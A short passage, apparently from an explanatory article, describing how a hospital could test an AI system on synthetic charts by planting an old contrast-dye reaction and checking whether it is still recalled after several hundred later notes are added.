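A hospital can investigate this itself when it tests the connection on synthetic records, which OpenAI advises doing before using real ones. The testers could put a reaction to contrast dye in the oldest note of a short chart and ask about it, then add several hundred later notes and ask again. If the second answer omits the reaction, doctors need to know before they rely on the system for real patients.
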